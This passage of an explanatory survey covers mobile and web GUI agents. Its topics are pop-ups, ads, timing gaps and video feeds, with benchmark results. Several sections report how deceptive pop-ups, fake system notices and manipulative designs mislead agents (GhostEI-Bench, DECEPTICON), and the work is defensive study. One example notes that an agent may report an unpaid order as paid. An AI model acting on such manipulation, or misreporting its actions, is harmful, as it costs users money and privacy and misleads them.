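An agent cannot simply close every pop-up. Of the pop-ups that Wu, Wang and colleagues collected, only 25% of those in the Chinese apps and 11% of those in the US apps were promotions. Permission requests made up another 21% and 23%. The rest were a mixed group that the researchers called functional because they neither advertised anything nor asked for permission. An agent can safely close many of these, but some will be dialogs that the task needs, such as a prompt to save a file.

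The right response to a pop-up depends on the task as well as the pop-up itself. Suppose a pop-up requests access to the phone's location. If the user asked for restaurants within walking distance, the app can't find them unless the agent grants access. If the user asked to repeat last week's noodle order to a saved address, the app doesn't need the phone's location, and the agent should probably refuse.

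*PrecogUI* (2026) describes an agent that identifies the type of system pop-up and then picks the safest option, such as "Cancel", "Deny" or "Allow only while in use". This is better than using one rule for all windows, and "Allow only while in use" is often a good compromise for location requests. But the safest option can still block the task, so the agent also has to check what the user asked for.

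Even an advertisement can be relevant. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the user wants the newest skincare set on promotion, and the recorded route to it includes tapping an element labelled "Ad".

Some tests don't measure whether an agent can tell which pop-ups it should close. *MobileBench-OL* (2026) inserts login pages, CAPTCHAs, advertisements and cookie notices, and the agent must close all of them. Any other action has no effect. Closing is always correct in this test because the real page lies underneath, but an agent that learned to close every pop-up would also close the login page of an app that requires an account.

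### SMAN-Bench: tasks in apps full of advertisements

Most of the tests in the previous section inserted pop-ups into apps. For part of SMAN-Bench, Xu and colleagues instead looked for apps that already had many. They chose 20 from third-party app stores and recorded 100 tasks in them without first logging in, installing updates, granting permissions or clearing away advertisements and subscription offers. The recordings contain static pop-ups, video advertisements and links to other apps. In some tasks, the annotators deliberately opened an advertisement to test whether an agent could return from it. Each task has at least five steps that involve such distractions, and the average task has 12.7 steps.

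The table compares these tasks with simple and complex ones in 49 more ordinary apps. All figures are percentages. Step accuracy is the share of actions that match the recording, and an agent succeeds only if every action matches. AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-E are software frameworks that turn a general model into a phone agent.

| Agent | Success, simple | Success, complex | Success, ad-heavy | Step accuracy, complex | Step accuracy, ad-heavy |
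|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-VL-Max with Mobile-Agent-E | 32.5 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 66.3 | 61.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 39.0 | 39.0 | 15.5 | 77.1 | 69.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.0 | 38.5 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 67.3 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 37.5 | 28.5 | 6.0 | 68.4 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o with AppAgent | 18.5 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 50.6 | 18.2 |

Advertisements have less effect than the success rates suggest, because the ad-heavy tasks are also longer, averaging 12.7 steps compared with 8.2 for the complex tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeds on 39.0% of the complex tasks and 15.5% of the ad-heavy ones. If its chance of error were the same at every step, a 39.0% success rate over 8.2 steps would fall to about 23% over 12.7 steps. On this rough estimate, length alone could account for about two thirds of the gap. The apps and tasks differ too, so none of these gaps is a robustness drop in the sense of the previous section.

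The framework around the model greatly affected how many ad-heavy tasks it completed. GPT-4o completed 1% of them with AppAgent and 14% with Mobile-Agent-E, which plans further ahead and draws on stored knowledge. The same switch raised Qwen-VL-Max's completion rate from 3% to 21%.

A second test, AITZ-Noise, gives a cleaner comparison. It takes the 2,504 recorded phone tasks in AITZ and inserts one of more than 150 advertisements at a random step in each. *Mobile-Bench-v2* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same benchmark, reports that the advertisement covers the button the agent should have tapped, so the agent has to close it first and the rest of the task happens one step later.

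Overall step accuracy fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 43.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 48.6% to 45.1% for OS-Atlas-7B. But on the steps with an advertisement, accuracy was only 17.4% and 21.7%, respectively. The overall drop is small because an AITZ task has seven or eight ordinary steps for each inserted one. Errors on the inserted steps are enough to explain nearly all of it.

The models did about as well as before on the other steps because this test also uses recorded screenshots, so a wrong tap doesn't affect later steps. On a live phone, a model that got four out of five advertisements wrong would often end up somewhere else. Xu and colleagues attribute the errors to the lack of advertisements in the models' training data.

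### What happens inside the model

These scores show that models pick the wrong button, but not why. In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason inside Qwen2-VL-7B, which processes the screenshot and the instruction through 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which controls how much the model draws on each region of the image and each word, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then transforms the result.

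The researchers showed the model pop-ups with a cross and a "Confirm" button. In the first 20 or so layers, the attention around the buttons was nearly the same whether the model went on to choose the cross or something else. The patterns diverged between layers 21 and 26.

Yan and colleagues first tried strengthening the layers where right and wrong choices look different, but this made the model worse at closing pop-ups. They then searched by trial and error, strengthening all 28 layers and narrowing the range from each end while tracking how often the model chose the cross. They settled on layers 7 to 18, well before right and wrong choices begin to look different. They argue that the middle layers connect the picture with the meaning of the instruction, while strengthening the later ones disrupts how the model combines that information.

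The change itself, which they call layer-wise scaling, is small:

$$X' = X_l + \alpha\,\mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(X_l)), \qquad X_{l+1} = X' + \alpha\,\mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(X'))$$

Here $X_l$ is the information entering layer $l$, and Norm brings it to a standard scale. In an unmodified model, $\alpha$ is 1. Yan and colleagues set it to 1.1 in the chosen layers by scaling the model's stored weights, which requires no new training. The heat maps then showed more attention on the cross.

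The method needs careful tuning. In one test, the model closed 8% of pop-ups without the change and 85% with it, but less than 1% when the researchers scaled only the attention part or only the MLP. In another test, it closed 95% with $\alpha$ at 1.10, 54% at 1.25 and 2% at 1.40. Each model needs its own choice of layers and its own $\alpha$, and only someone with access to the weights can make the change.

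The main test used 2,400 screenshots, made by adding 12 styles of pop-up to 200 screens. The unmodified Qwen2-VL-7B chose the cross 18.9% of the time when the pop-up's text was unrelated to the user's request and 14.8% when it was related. Scaling raised these figures to 66.4% and 68.3%. LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B started at 68.6% and 60.8%, and scaling raised its figures to 81.2% and 78.0%.

For Qwen2-VL-7B, adding a sentence to the prompt worked even better than scaling. When told to try closing the page if it contained nothing useful, the model chose the cross 96.3% and 92.7% of the time. But every screenshot in this test contained a pop-up, and closing it was the only correct answer, so a model that always pressed the cross would have scored 100%. Yan and colleagues found the prompt much less reliable on screens that mixed pop-ups with useful buttons.

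They also tested whole tasks, which better reflect everyday use. They took 224 recorded phone tasks that another model, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, could complete without error, and added a pop-up near the top of the screen at one random step in each. The model then completed 42 (18.75%). It completed 68 (30.36%) with scaling, 55 with a fixed warning in the prompt, and 59 with both. Scaling was the best of these defences, but the model still failed more than two thirds of the tasks after a single pop-up.

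With scaling, the model closed the pop-up in about 94 tasks but completed only 68, so it must have made new mistakes elsewhere. The published scores imply that its accuracy on ordinary steps fell from almost 100% to about 91%. Yan and colleagues call the effect on normal performance negligible, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. However, the selection of tasks exaggerates this drop. The unmodified model had solved all of them, so any change could only add errors on the ordinary steps, and the test leaves out tasks that the unmodified model failed but the modified model might solve.

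Yan and colleagues found that the model still often failed in two situations. It tends to follow a pop-up's instructions when the screen is nearly empty and there is little else to look at. If a pop-up appears while the agent is entering text, the model almost always ignores it and keeps typing. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate the keyboard with typing and no longer checks what else is on the screen.

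Scaling also doesn't identify which pop-ups the task needs. Yan and colleagues say that identifying them depends on the model's understanding, and that a malicious window can look so much like a legitimate one that even people can't tell them apart.

### Advertisements that pose as system notices

Ordinary advertisements often imitate system alerts or update notices. In *My parents' Android phones were ruined by invasive ads* (*Android Authority*), Walker (2026) describes how his father saw such an advertisement in a preinstalled office app, tapped its false "Update" button and ended up installing numerous bogus PDF apps. Walker later found a similar advertisement on YouTube, with a message that the user's PDF app was out of date. The PDF reader in the survey by Wu and colleagues also showed false system warnings.

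Advertisements that imitate system notices are a particular problem for agents because an agent sometimes should obey a real notice, for example when an app won't open without an update. A false notice uses the same wording and offers a plausible reason to tap. The agent may also be unable to check which app produced the window, especially if it sees only a screenshot.

Web tests suggest that agents are easier to manipulate than people. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) built 600 web tasks and collected 100 from real websites, each with a design meant to push users into something they did not want, such as an unexpected expense or a loss of privacy. The designs worked on agents in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. *Don't Click That* (2026) cites another web study, TrickyArena, in which a single such design misled agents 41% of the time and stronger agents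 were more susceptible.

### GhostEI-Bench: deception on a phone

*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested deception on an emulated Android phone with 14 apps. In 75 of the 110 cases, a deceptive pop-up or text message appears while the agent is working. In 24, the user's own instruction is harmful, and in 11, the phone already contains sensitive information that the agent might mishandle.

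A language model reviews each run and decides whether the agent completed the legitimate task, fell for the deception fully or partly, or failed for some unrelated reason. From these labels, Chen and colleagues calculate a vulnerability rate:

$$VR = \frac{FAS + PAS}{N - BF}$$

$FAS$ and $PAS$ are the numbers of full and partial successes for the attacker, $N$ is the total number of cases, and $BF$ ("benign failure") is the number of unrelated failures. Leaving out benign failures keeps an agent from looking safe just because it got stuck before the deception could work.

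| Agent | Completed | Deceived, fully or partly | Unrelated failure | Vulnerability rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 12 | 37 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 36 | 20 | 40.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 45 | 39 | 27 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 45 | 28 | 54.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 43 | 32 | 55.1 |

Chen and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and framework, and nearly all were deceived at rates between 40% and about 55%. GPT-5 had a clearly lower rate and also completed the most tasks, so the most capable agent in this test was the hardest to deceive. *Don't Click That* reports the opposite for the web. All of these models are now more than a year old, and their successors may do better.

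The rates cover all 110 cases, not just those with pop-ups. Pop-ups and messages that appeared during the task deceived the agents more often than harmful instructions or sensitive information already on the phone did. The rows in the table add up to slightly more than 110, apparently because a few agents completed the task and were deceived in the same run.

The realism of the pop-ups is also debatable. In *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that Android largely prevents outsiders from placing windows over other apps. They instead tested misleading text in places such as posts and product listings, and it misled agents 42.0% of the time on average. Their objection applies less to advertisements, because the app itself displays them.

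Chen and colleagues tried two possible defences. The first was self-reflection, in which the agent reviews its actions before continuing. The vulnerability rate fell from 54.9% to 48.8% for GPT-4o and from 41.7% to 34.6% for GPT-5-chat-latest, a separate version of GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks. One model was deceived six fewer times and the other eight, so some of the improvement could be chance.

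The second was to have the model reason at length before acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for 30 deceptions instead of 36, but its unrelated failures rose from 20 to 35, and its vulnerability rate stayed at 40.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 55.1% to 60.0%.

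## What goes wrong when the screen changes while the agent is thinking?

An agent's tap usually reaches the app several seconds after the screenshot it is based on was taken. Researchers call this delay the observation-to-action gap, and most of it is spent waiting for the model to produce its answer. If the screen changes during the gap, an action that was correct for the screenshot can be stale when it reaches the app, like the earlier tap on the wrong "Reorder" button.

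### How long is the gap?

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap averages 6.51 seconds on desktop computers and ranges from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android. The desktop and Android figures come from separate earlier studies and do not measure quite the same thing.

The desktop figure is from Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. Xu ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work, and measured the time between capturing the screenshot and sending the click or keystroke. The gaps ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds. With only ten tasks, the average is rough, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 9 seconds.

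The Android range comes from *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which timed five agents on a phone, with three tasks per agent and ten trials of each task. The low end is AutoGLM's average on its quickest task and the high end is Mobile-Agent-v3's average on its slowest, so single steps can be shorter or longer. The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of task. AutoGLM and mobiagent averaged between 4 and 6 seconds on every task, while the other three averaged between about 10 and 15.

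Running the model on the phone avoids the delay of contacting a server, but a phone computes slowly. In *PastForward*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a small, 2-billion-parameter model on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. The model took 8.57 seconds per step on average, and one step in ten took longer than 10.45 seconds. The app then took 2.52 seconds on average to show the next screen. *MobileExplorer* (2026) reports tens of seconds of reasoning per step on phones, compared with one or two seconds for a tap or a screen transition.

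A long gap does harm only if something relevant changes during it. On OSWorld, Su and colleagues found that the screen changed noticeably during the gap in 17.4% of steps. The area around the agent's target changed in only 1.2% of actions that had a target, because desktop programs are mostly static. On DynaCU-Bench, a set of web tasks with live dashboards, rotating carousels and games, the target area changed in 15.9% of such actions when the researchers switched off a check that normally catches these changes. Neither benchmark uses phone apps, but an app whose banners load late could plausibly fall between the two.

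### A banner loads after two seconds

Suppose an agent is about to pay for a food order on a phone whose screen is 2,400 pixels high. In the screenshot, the "Pay" button runs from 1,730 to 1,870 pixels below the top of the screen, and the agent decides to tap its centre, at 1,800.

Two seconds after the screenshot, an advertisement banner 200 pixels high loads just above the button. It fills the space from 1,730 to 1,930 and pushes the top of "Pay" down to 1,930. With a gap of 4.18 seconds, the lowest average that Qian and colleagues measured on Android, the tap comes more than two seconds after the banner loads. It lands at 1,800, on the advertisement, and opens the advertiser's page.

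The model correctly interpreted the screen it was given, but the agent's history now includes a tap on "Pay". If the agent relies on that history, it may report an unpaid order as paid.

People tap banners by accident too. Google's *Discouraged banner implementations* tells developers not to put banners right next to buttons, because placing them so close is one of the biggest causes of accidental clicks. But a person normally keeps looking at the screen while reaching for a button, whereas an ordinary agent doesn't look again until after it has tapped.

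Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested nearly this case, though on a computer. In their Displaced Button task, the agent must click "Continue" on a form, but a banner pushes the button down two seconds after the page appears. The open model Qwen3.8-27B missed the button in all 100 trials when it clicked the position from its original screenshot, and hit it in all 100 when the software refreshed that position just before the click.

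### Four events in every step

The length of the gap does not show why an action failed. Chen and Wang therefore record four events in each step:

- **Environment change (E):** something relevant to the task changes on the screen.
- **Observation (O):** a screenshot becomes available to the agent.
- **Decision commitment (D):** the agent fixes its action and can no longer revise it.
- **Action receipt (A):** the app receives the tap or text.

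The gap is then the sum of two parts, the time to decide and the time to deliver the action:

$$A - O = (D - O) + (A - D)$$

A change can happen in either part, and the agent may or may not have $O'$, the first screenshot that shows it. Failures fall into four kinds, depending on the order of these events.

| Failure | Order of events | Example on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | E comes before D, but no screenshot shows the change by then | The banner loads while the agent is thinking, and the harness takes no new screenshot |
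| Stale | E, then O′, then D, but the decision rests on an older screenshot | The harness photographs the banner, but the model is still working from the first picture |
| Invalidated | D, then E, then A | The banner loads after the agent has chosen its tap and before the tap reaches the app |
| Late | A comes after the opportunity has closed | The agent taps "Undo" after the message containing it has disappeared |

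The peanut warning in the earlier example, which appeared and disappeared between two screenshots, would also count as "missed", because $O'$ never happens. Videos and live feeds produce many such cases, which the next section covers.

Su and colleagues use "stale" in the broader sense introduced earlier, which can include actions that Chen and Wang would class as missed or invalidated. The four categories also overlap a little, since a disappearing notification both changes the screen and ends an opportunity.

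Chen and Wang use two runs to show why the extra detail is useful. In both, an agent tries to click a notification before it disappears, but the click arrives 400 milliseconds after the screenshot and fails. In the timeline below, the times of the events between the screenshot and the click are illustrative.

| | 0 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 350 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Screenshot (O) | Agent commits (D) | Notification disappears (E) | | Click arrives (A) |
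| Run 2 | Screenshot (O) | | Notification disappears (E) | Agent commits (D) | Click arrives (A) |

In run 1, the click was still correct when the agent committed to it. A newer screenshot at that moment would not have helped, because it would have shown the notification still in place. The harness needed to deliver the click faster. In run 2, the notification had already gone when the agent committed, but the latest available screenshot still showed it. Faster delivery would have saved at most 50 milliseconds, and the click would still have come too late. A fresh screenshot before commitment would have shown that the notification was gone.

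A harness that logs only the 400-millisecond total would record these two runs as the same failure.

### Paused, Replay and Live

Chen and Wang built a test called ChronotopeGym and ran the same tasks under three conditions to separate the effects of timing from ordinary mistakes.

| Condition | What the agent receives while it thinks | Which actions succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | Nothing new, because the task is frozen | Those that are right for the frozen screen |
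| Replay | The same changing screenshots as in Live, at the same times | Those that are right for the first screenshot |
| Live | Changing screenshots | Those that are right when the app receives them |

If an agent does worse in Replay than in Paused, the changing pictures themselves must be confusing it. The agent receives the same pictures at the same times in Replay and Live, so if it does worse in Live, it must be because the task moved on before the action arrived.

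The five tasks cover different ways for a correct action to become wrong:

| Task | What the agent must do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearing Notification | Click a temporary button | The button disappears after 1 to 16 seconds |
| Moving Balloon | Click a balloon | The balloon drifts at up to 16 pixels per second, or jumps once |
| Expiring Authenticator Code | Type the four-digit code on the screen | A new code replaces it after 2 seconds |
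| Displaced Button | Click "Continue" | A banner pushes the button down after 2 seconds |
| Reversing Trading Signal | Buy, sell or wait, following a fixed rule | The signal reverses after 2 seconds |

Chen and Wang ran 100 trials for each setting. Every agent first had to pass a check in the Paused condition, so a failure in Live is unlikely to mean that the agent could not do the task at all.

When a notification stayed on screen for 4 seconds, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and failed every Live trial. It picked the right target each time, but it took 5.3 seconds to respond, and by then the notification had disappeared. A benchmark that pauses while the model computes would have given the agent a perfect score.

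The results on Moving Balloon and Reversing Trading Signal are more informative because the agent met the deadline but still failed. Success again fell from 100% in both Paused and Replay to zero in Live. With the balloon moving at 8 pixels per second, the agent clicked where the balloon had been. On the trading task, it placed an order based on the old signal.

A click aimed at an old position can still hit a moving target if the target has not gone far:

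$$v\,(A - O) < m$$

Here $v$ is the target's speed and $m$ is the distance from the chosen point to the edge of the target, measured opposite to the direction of movement. The results fit this rule. Clicks at the balloon's original position always hit at 1 and 2 pixels per second and always missed at 4. If these clicks also took about 5.3 seconds, the balloon had moved about 11 pixels at 2 pixels per second and about 21 at 4, so the edge would be somewhere between 11 and 21 pixels from the chosen point.

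To rule out response time as the explanation, Chen and Wang then kept the model call, the time the agent committed to the click and the time the click arrived the same, and changed only which screenshot the click's position came from. At speeds from 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed and clicks based on the latest one always hit. The hit rate of a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, rose from 0% to 69% at 8 pixels per second. Updating the position would not have helped on the trading task, because the agent had to change its decision from buying to selling.

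Chen and Wang wrote all five synthetic tasks for the experiment and ran the models on one local machine with a single NVIDIA GB10 graphics processor. None of the tasks ran on a phone. The scores of exactly 0% and 100% are partly due to the experiment's design. If a change always comes at the same moment and the model always takes about the same time, nearly every trial will end the same way. In a real app, a banner might load after half a second on one visit and after six seconds on the next, so the same agent would sometimes tap the right button. The experiment is good evidence of how these failures happen, but it gives no estimate of how often they happen on phones.

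### What would a faster agent fix?

A faster agent will catch more short-lived opportunities. Chen and Wang ran Qwen3.8-27B in Agent S3, a framework for computer agents that has the model write out checks and plans at each step. The model succeeded in 88% of Live trials with 16 seconds to respond, but in none with 8 seconds. Chen and Wang's own framework cut the median response time by 85.5%, mostly by having the model write less, and the same model then succeeded every time with either limit. With a 1-second limit, the model never succeeded in either framework.

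A smaller model can also save time. One with 0.8 billion parameters reached 96% in Chen and Wang's framework with a 2-second limit. But a small model may choose the wrong action on a harder task.

Phone apps often set limits of this length. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists documented display times for common interface elements. Android's "toasts", brief messages such as "Payment failed", last 2 or 3.5 seconds. The design guidelines for "snackbars", which can also contain a button such as "Undo", recommend 4 to 10 seconds. Even the shortest average gap that Qian and colleagues measured is longer than both toast display times, so a toast that appears just after the screenshot will usually be gone before the agent looks again.

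In the banner example, a faster agent helps only if its tap lands before the banner loads. Park and colleagues' method speeds up a whole step, including the wait for the next screen, by a factor of 1.63 to 2.36 on the phones and other small devices they tested. With that speedup, the 11-second step on the Galaxy would take about 5 to 7 seconds. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026) reports cutting the model's time per step by up to 85%. If the full reduction applied to the Galaxy's 8.57 seconds, the model would answer in about 1.3 seconds. The tap would then land before a banner that loads after 2 seconds, but not before one that loads after 1 second.

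Speed therefore makes missed, stale and invalidated actions less likely, but the agent still acts on an old view of the screen, so a change at the wrong moment can make an action fail. To prevent this, the harness has to check the screen again before the tap and then keep, correct or cancel the action. A later section compares ways of doing this.

### Thinking before the event

Dong and colleagues tested a different approach, in which the agent does most of its thinking before the event. In their computer test, a prompt to press one of three keys appears briefly. An ordinary agent waits for the prompt, then calls the model and presses the key, which takes a median of 567 milliseconds. The alternative agent writes a rule for each key before the prompt appears, such as "if the prompt asks for Enter, press Enter". When the prompt appears, the same model only has to pick the matching rule, which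 is a much shorter answer.

When the prompt stayed up for 650 milliseconds, the ordinary agent succeeded in 21 of 42 trials and the prepared one in 33. At 500 milliseconds, the ordinary agent never succeeded, while the prepared one succeeded in 28 trials. A third version predicted two steps ahead but still had to generate a full answer after the prompt appeared, and it never succeeded. The model and task were the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that the time spent generating text caused the failures.

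The method needs the screen to stay quiet long enough for the model to write its rules, about 2.4 seconds in this set-up. With 1 second or less, the prepared agent failed every trial, and with 4 seconds it succeeded in all 42. The model also has to write the right number of rules. When limited to one, two or seven rules in a version with five possible keys, the agent pressed a wrong key in 12 to 15 of 42 trials. In a payment app, the equivalent mistake could cost money. Only two of the six models that Dong and colleagues tried benefited from the method, both from the same family.

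Preparation also depends on knowing the possible responses in advance. On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, the prepared agent solved 6 and the ordinary one 7. The prepared agent did better on dashboards, where it could list the right responses beforehand. The ordinary agent did better when a task needed several steps or when a value or a button's position appeared only at the last moment. The late banner is a problem of this last kind, because the agent cannot know where "Pay" will be until the banner has loaded.

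Phone screens can be hard to predict even in quiet apps. In AndroidWorld, Park and colleagues found that when an agent repeated an earlier action on a matching screen, the same next screen followed only 52 to 59% of the time.

Watching the screen more closely does not make up for a slow model either. NightWatch, a system by Su and colleagues, monitors the screen while the agent is thinking and can interrupt it when something changes. With the larger model, the agent failed 21 of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks in every run, with or without NightWatch. On those tasks, the model took an average of 9.1 seconds to generate each action, and the message or game piece it needed had often changed again before it finished.

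## Can agents follow videos, feeds and messages that keep changing?

Even a fast, well-timed agent can fail if none of its screenshots contain the information it needs. A warning may appear and vanish between two screenshots, or the answer may become clear only over half a minute of video.

Ordinary computer agents take one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds and receive no audio, according to *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026). In one of the paper's browser tasks, a page shows five customer reviews one at a time, changing every few seconds, and the agent must count how many contain the word "excellent". An agent that takes five screenshots at its own pace may capture one review twice and miss another. It has to keep taking screenshots until it has captured all five reviews, and keep track of which ones it has counted.

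Giving the model its earlier screenshots doesn't solve the problem. The harness took each one just after an action, so they also don't show what happened between screenshots.

### What more frames cost

The obvious remedy is to take more screenshots, but developers pay for a model's input by the token, a small unit of text or image. Anthropic's *Vision* documentation gives the number of tokens in an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high as

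$$\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For newer Claude models, a phone screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels comes to 39 × 86, or 3,354 tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million tokens, that is about 1.3 cents. One screenshot per second for a minute comes to about 200,000 tokens and 80 cents. Halving the width and height cuts the cost to about a quarter, but makes small print harder to read.

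Models that accept video can process it with fewer tokens. According to Google's *Video understanding* documentation, Gemini models use roughly 100 tokens per second of video at low resolution and 300 at high resolution, so a minute takes 6,000 to 18,000 tokens. By default, the models sample one frame per second. This would catch the two-second peanut warning from the earlier example, but a message that lasts half a second has an even chance of appearing in a frame.

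A model can also choose which parts of a video to look at. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, describe a feature that searches a video and looks more closely where needed. They report up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy. According to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%*, these figures come from different tests, and the test with the largest token saving had the smallest accuracy gain. The feature works on uploaded files and YouTube videos. An agent in a live app has no such file unless the harness records the screen, which still requires deciding what to record.

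Giving an agent more to observe can lower token costs if it then needs fewer steps. Li and Shi built a system that gives an agent frames captured between its steps, transcripts of speech and its own written notes. Token costs fell by 15 to 50% on the commercial models they measured, because the agents needed about half as many steps. However, tasks took longer with models that answer quickly. The extra frames also lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 12 percentage points, apparently because extra images of any kind made it worse at choosing where to click. A cheaper option is to have a small model watch the screen continuously and alert the main one to changes, much as Su and colleagues do with NightWatch.

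### LivingScreen: choosing what to watch

A person scrolling through short videos decides within a second or two whether each one is worth watching. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LivingScreen, a benchmark for testing whether agents can do the same.

They first extended the usual mathematical model of the task so that the app can change by itself. In simplified notation, their version is

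$$s(t) \sim \Phi(s_k,\ t - t_k), \qquad o_k = \text{the screen from } t_k \text{ to } t_k + d_k$$

In the first formula, $s(t)$ is the state of the app at time $t$, and $s_k$ is its state at time $t_k$, just after the agent's last action. The rule $\Phi$ describes how the app changes from then on, for example as a video plays. In the second, $d_k$ is how long the agent watches, which it chooses along with where to tap, and the observation $o_k$ is what the screen shows during that time.

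The benchmark runs in a browser-based replica of a short-video app with a phone-sized screen. The agent can swipe between videos, jump along the progress bar, read comments, and like, save or report a clip. It sees only screenshots and screen recordings, never the video files or the page's code. The "watch" tool records the screen for up to 60 seconds at a frame rate the agent picks, and the "wait" tool lets the video play without recording it. Each run has a limit of 30 steps, and only the latest image or clip stays in the model's input.

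LivingScreen has 499 tasks and 1,528 videos, nearly all of them real clips from Chinese collections. A task's feed contains between five and six videos on average. The tasks fall into three tiers:

- **Actions:** like, save, comment on or report a given video, or move to a given point in the feed or in a clip.
- **Understanding:** answer a multiple-choice question that draws on several videos or their comments, such as a count across clips. Some questions have no answer, to test whether the agent admits it.
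- **Applications:** check a disputed event against several clips, report videos that break a rule, or behave like a user with certain interests.

To make sure the tasks required watching, Yao and colleagues gave a language model only the titles, hashtags and author descriptions. They removed every task it could solve, which was about a quarter of them.

### Scoring one task

LivingScreen reports each agent's success rate, average number of steps, and watch ratio, which is the share of the feed's total running time that the agent recorded.

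Suppose a feed has six videos of 20 seconds each, and the agent must report every clip of someone riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Only the third and fifth clips qualify. (This example is invented, but it follows the benchmark's rules, and it assumes that a report takes one tap.) Three agents might score as follows:

| What the agent watches | What it reports | Success | Steps | Watch ratio |
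|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 seconds of every clip, then 6 more of the third and fifth | Third and fifth | 1 | 16 | 24/120 = 20% |
| Every clip to the end | Third and fifth | 1 | 14 | 120/120 = 100% |
| 2 seconds of every clip | Third only | 0 | 13 | 12/120 = 10% |

The first agent takes six short looks and two longer ones, swipes five times, reports twice and ends with "finish". The second takes fewer steps but watches five times as much, so it would score as more efficient on a benchmark that counted only steps. The third gets no credit for the clip it found, because the final state of the app has to match the answer exactly.

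### Watching too much and too little

Yao and colleagues tested 13 models. Nine accept video directly, while the Claude and GPT models received recordings as a series of images. The table shows seven of the 13. All figures are percentages, and the averages weight each tier equally.

| | Actions | Understanding | Applications | Average success | Average watch ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
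| People | 100.0 | 88.0 | 94.1 | 94.0 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 64.2 | 46.8 | 66.2 | 11.6 |
| Seed-1.8 | 86.8 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 65.6 | 25.1 |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 88.6 | 68.3 | 37.6 | 64.8 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 45.1 | 27.7 | 45.6 | 8.5 |
| Seed-1.6 | 74.6 | 45.8 | 10.9 | 43.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 14.4 |

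The Claude and GPT models' scores probably reflect more than how they watch video. GPT-5.5 failed about half of the simplest tasks, such as liking a given clip, and moderating a feed also requires pressing buttons such as "report" reliably. The benchmark's instructions call for screen positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but Anthropic states that Claude gives positions in pixels, which may have lowered the Claude models' scores. Anthropic and Google have released newer models since this test, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

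How much of the feed they watch doesn't explain the gap between people and models. On the application tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded 14.1% of the feed and people watched 17.5%. Seed-1.8 recorded 53.1% but failed more than half the tasks.

People and models divided their attention differently. In the two harder tiers, Yao and colleagues found that people glanced at 52.0% of videos, watching no more than a tenth of each. None of the four strongest models glanced at more than 26%. These models skipped more videos entirely than people did, and they usually watched a large part of the ones they stopped at. Seed-1.8 watched 31.7% of videos nearly to the end.

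An annotator then read 100 runs from each of these four models. In 39 to 61% of runs, depending on the model, the agent watched too little of a relevant video. In 25 to 43%, it spent a long time on a video that was irrelevant or that it had already understood. Between 9 and 24% of runs contained both mistakes.

Yao and colleagues call this the dominant failure of current agents, but their figures don't measure how many tasks failed because of it. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, 67% of the runs contained at least one of the two mistakes, but the model solved about 59% of tasks in those tiers. If the sample is typical, at least a quarter of its runs succeeded despite a mistake. Watching an irrelevant clip wastes time and money but often does no other harm.

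Telling a model how to watch did not help. Yao and colleagues gave Seed-1.8 three different instructions:

| Instruction | Watch ratio | Runs with too little watching | Runs with too much | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 25.1 | 48 | 43 | 65.6 |
| Watch less | 19.3 | 59 | 32 | 56.3 |
| Watch more | 32.2 | 40 | 69 | 57.1 |
| Glance first, as people do | 23.6 | 50 | 36 | 59.4 |

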